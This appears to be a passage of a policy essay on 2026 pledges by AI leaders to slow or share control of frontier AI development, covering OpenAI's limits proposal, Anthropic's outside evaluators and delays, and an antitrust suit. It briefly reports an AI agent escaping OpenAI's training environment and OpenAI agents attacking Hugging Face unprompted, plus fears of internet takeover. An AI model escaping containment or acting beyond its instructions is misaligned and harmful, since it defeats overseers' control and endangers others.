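At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco the next month, Altman said that people shouldn't trust any one person with this technology, including him. "The board can fire me," he said, and he thought that was important. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* reported that he also wanted the board to eventually be democratized to include all of humanity. Five months later the board fired him, but he returned within days. OpenAI has never given the public a vote on who sits on the board.

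In the April 2026 principles, Altman returned to the idea of public control, writing that key decisions about AI should come from "democratic processes" and not from AI laboratories alone. He did not say which decisions OpenAI would hand over, or to whom. He also reserved the right to change the principles but promised to explain any change. The offer was less specific than his proposal for an elected board ten years earlier, although OpenAI by then had far more to share.

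### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a shared industry standard. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

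OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the tester looks up the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The score is

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities).

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. Roughly, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

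A shared measure would help, because companies can't keep to a common limit if each defines capability differently. But perplexity measures only part of what makes a model dangerous. After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further, which can make it much better at long tasks without improving its perplexity. The companies would also have to use the same test passages and make sure that no model had been trained on them.

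Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits", which fairly describes its immediate effect. The agency that ran the Marshall Plan made the same mistake when it promised to raise or cut countries' aid without setting the base amounts.

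Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already suggested in their May 2023 essay that companies might agree, with the backing of an international body, to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. The companies agreed on no such limit in the next three and a half years.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman cite the pause as a reason for shared rules, since cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. It is also evidence that one company can slow down without an agreement when it thinks the danger is serious enough.

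### What Amodei has promised to do alone

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed his mind during 2026 about slowing AI development. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he thought in January that a slowdown was essentially impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies stopped. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

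Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In addition, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it.
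2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. It promised the outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent. The evaluators check whether Anthropic follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Some had started work by late November.

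With most promises to slow down, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept them. Outside evaluators address this weakness. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank supervisor works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct. Anthropic has given its evaluators information and some influence, and they can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic can still release it. Puel says no AI company had previously committed to unilateral measures of this kind, but considers the measures modest.

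On November 30, a few hours before Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Amodei announced two measures that slow Anthropic's own work. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it had time to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

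Both measures require some sacrifice, but they are small compared with what Amodei says is needed. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The six-week pause is about a ninth of one year. He acknowledged that the 14-day wait was much shorter than the 60 days he had called for, as Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports. Amodei anticipated the objection that six weeks is short. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

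Amodei also made a promise that doesn't depend on competitors or anyone else acting first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he thinks AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But Anthropic alone decides when its belief has changed, just as OpenAI decides when its charter applies.

### What Anthropic will do only if others do

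In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", according to Lawfare. It thought the world should have the option to pause, but did not promise to pause alone.

The next month more than 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build tools for verifiably slowing AI development. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. One criticism, as summarized by The AI Daily Brief, was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. That criticism applies more strongly to Amodei than to most signatories because, unlike an ordinary engineer, he can order a delay at Anthropic.

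Anthropic's largest offer to share control is a proposed law. In June it asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay releases that could cause a catastrophe, Quartz reported. The law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that each developer should have at least one qualified independent evaluator. In November Amodei proposed that legislation also cover embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development.

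Under such a law, Anthropic would lose the final decision on some releases and could not take it back. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they have followed the law. These positions would disadvantage Anthropic if Congress acts, but until then the company keeps the power it has asked the government to take.

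### Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September proposal on the day he published it, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Altman made the most specific commitment, saying OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have and promising details soon.

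Elon Musk only posted, "Dario is right." In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and he founded xAI that same year. In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that a slowdown had no chance because Musk would never take part. In his September post, Musk agreed publicly but named nothing that his company would do.

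Demis Hassabis has suggested for years that countries run an international research project on advanced AI, modeled on CERN, alongside a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor dangerous work. The project could give control to a new institution, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have done for uranium. But governments would have to set it up, Google would have to agree to take part, and Hassabis can't commit Google to that.

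Zuckerberg joined a voluntary agreement at the White House on September 29, 2026. Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg said the companies had accepted several layers of auditing so that the public could be confident the technology worked as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But he elects Meta's whole board, so he can replace the directors responsible for this oversight.

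### The antitrust lawsuit

Amodei's second step could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The section bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly could be one. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver or a new law. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

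On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim the companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying customers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want a court order against the alleged agreement and damages of three times their losses.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the executives' own statements and press reports, and cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

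The lawsuit makes it awkward for executives to promise publicly to slow down together, because a more specific promise looks more like an illegal agreement. Vague statements like Musk's are safer. This legal risk is a legitimate reason to avoid specifics, but executives can also use it as an excuse.

Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation on safety antitrust law prevents. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that companies have more room to work together than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing arrangements offer some protection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes other ways to structure the talks. Companies can't get an individual waiver from the EU, which stopped granting them in 2004.

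The law restricts agreements between competitors, so a company that slows down by itself does not need a waiver. Anthropic did not need one for its six-week delay, nor did OpenAI for its pause in September.

### The US government, China and investors

The Trump administration has resisted the companies' request for an exemption, calling it "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That suspicion is reasonable, since a limit agreed among the leading companies could also protect their lead. The administration's own accord with the companies is voluntary, though Open Magazine reports that officials were considering whether to make it binding.

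The government can already take control when it wants to. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. The companies' power over releases therefore depends partly on the government choosing not to intervene, much as Jon Postel's authority over the internet's root did in 1998.

American companies can slow down for only so long before Chinese companies catch up. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He argues that export controls can help preserve that lead while the United States seeks an agreement, and he welcomed a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. But an American executive can't make Chinese companies slow down, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether they had.

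Investors are a different kind of obstacle. Anthropic issued its June statement about a pause days after confidentially filing to go public, and Scientific American reported that skeptics saw such announcements as a business strategy. Karpf noted in September that the company was telling investors its potential market was $30 trillion. Investors who buy shares on that basis expect growth. However, they can't vote out Anthropic's founders, who gave themselves a majority of the general vote partly to resist this kind of pressure. The founders need investors' money, but they have less reason than most executives to say that shareholders would not let them slow down.

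Some of these obstacles are outside an executive's control, but each leaves something an executive could do now.

| Outside an executive's power | What an executive could still do |
|---|---|
| Antitrust law bars some agreements between competitors | Slow down alone, and publish the conditions for starting again |
| Congress has not let the government block releases | Give that right to an outside body by contract |
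| Chinese companies may not slow down | Accept inspection, which need not delay a model |
| Rivals have not agreed on a common limit | Set a limit for the company's own models |
| Investors want growth | Explain the limits before selling more shares |

OpenAI's agreement with California protects the right of the company's safety committee to halt a release, which shows that a company can accept binding limits on its releases without a new federal law.

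### Whether a conditional offer costs anything

Skeptics say that an executive who offers to slow down only if everyone else does has given up nothing. The expected cost of such an offer is

chance that the others accept × cost of slowing down.

Suppose a chief executive offers to pause if every rival does too, and a pause would cost the company $50 billion. If the executive thinks there is a 2 percent chance that every rival will accept, the offer has an expected cost of $1 billion. If Giansiracusa is right that the chance is zero, the offer costs nothing and still brings good publicity. The Baruch Plan had a similar weakness, because the United States would have given up its bombs last.

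Amodei's September proposal was a better test than most, because his main American rivals agreed to it within a day. But they agreed only to a general idea, and no company had to slow down as a result. The harder questions about limits, checks and penalties remained open, and antitrust law gave the companies a reason not to settle them together.

Executives reply that a company that stops alone only passes the lead to a less careful one. This is a good argument against a long pause but a poor one against a delay shorter than the company's lead. Suppose Anthropic is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. A six-week delay would leave it seven weeks ahead, but a year's pause would put it 39 weeks behind. A company that is already behind has less room to delay, but the argument doesn't apply to it because it has no lead to pass on.

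The argument also assumes that the careful company would use its lead well, which Mowshowitz (2026) doubts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei says Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts the company, but says it doesn't always do so.

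Executives' fear of losing the lead is a better reason for offering to slow down only if competitors do than for keeping every decision inside the company. If Anthropic let its evaluators block a release until it fixed a specified danger, it would lose time only when they found one. An elected board might choose to go just as fast as Altman would. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. The executives' offers do least to answer that objection, because in nearly all of them the company would still decide how fast to go and when to stop.
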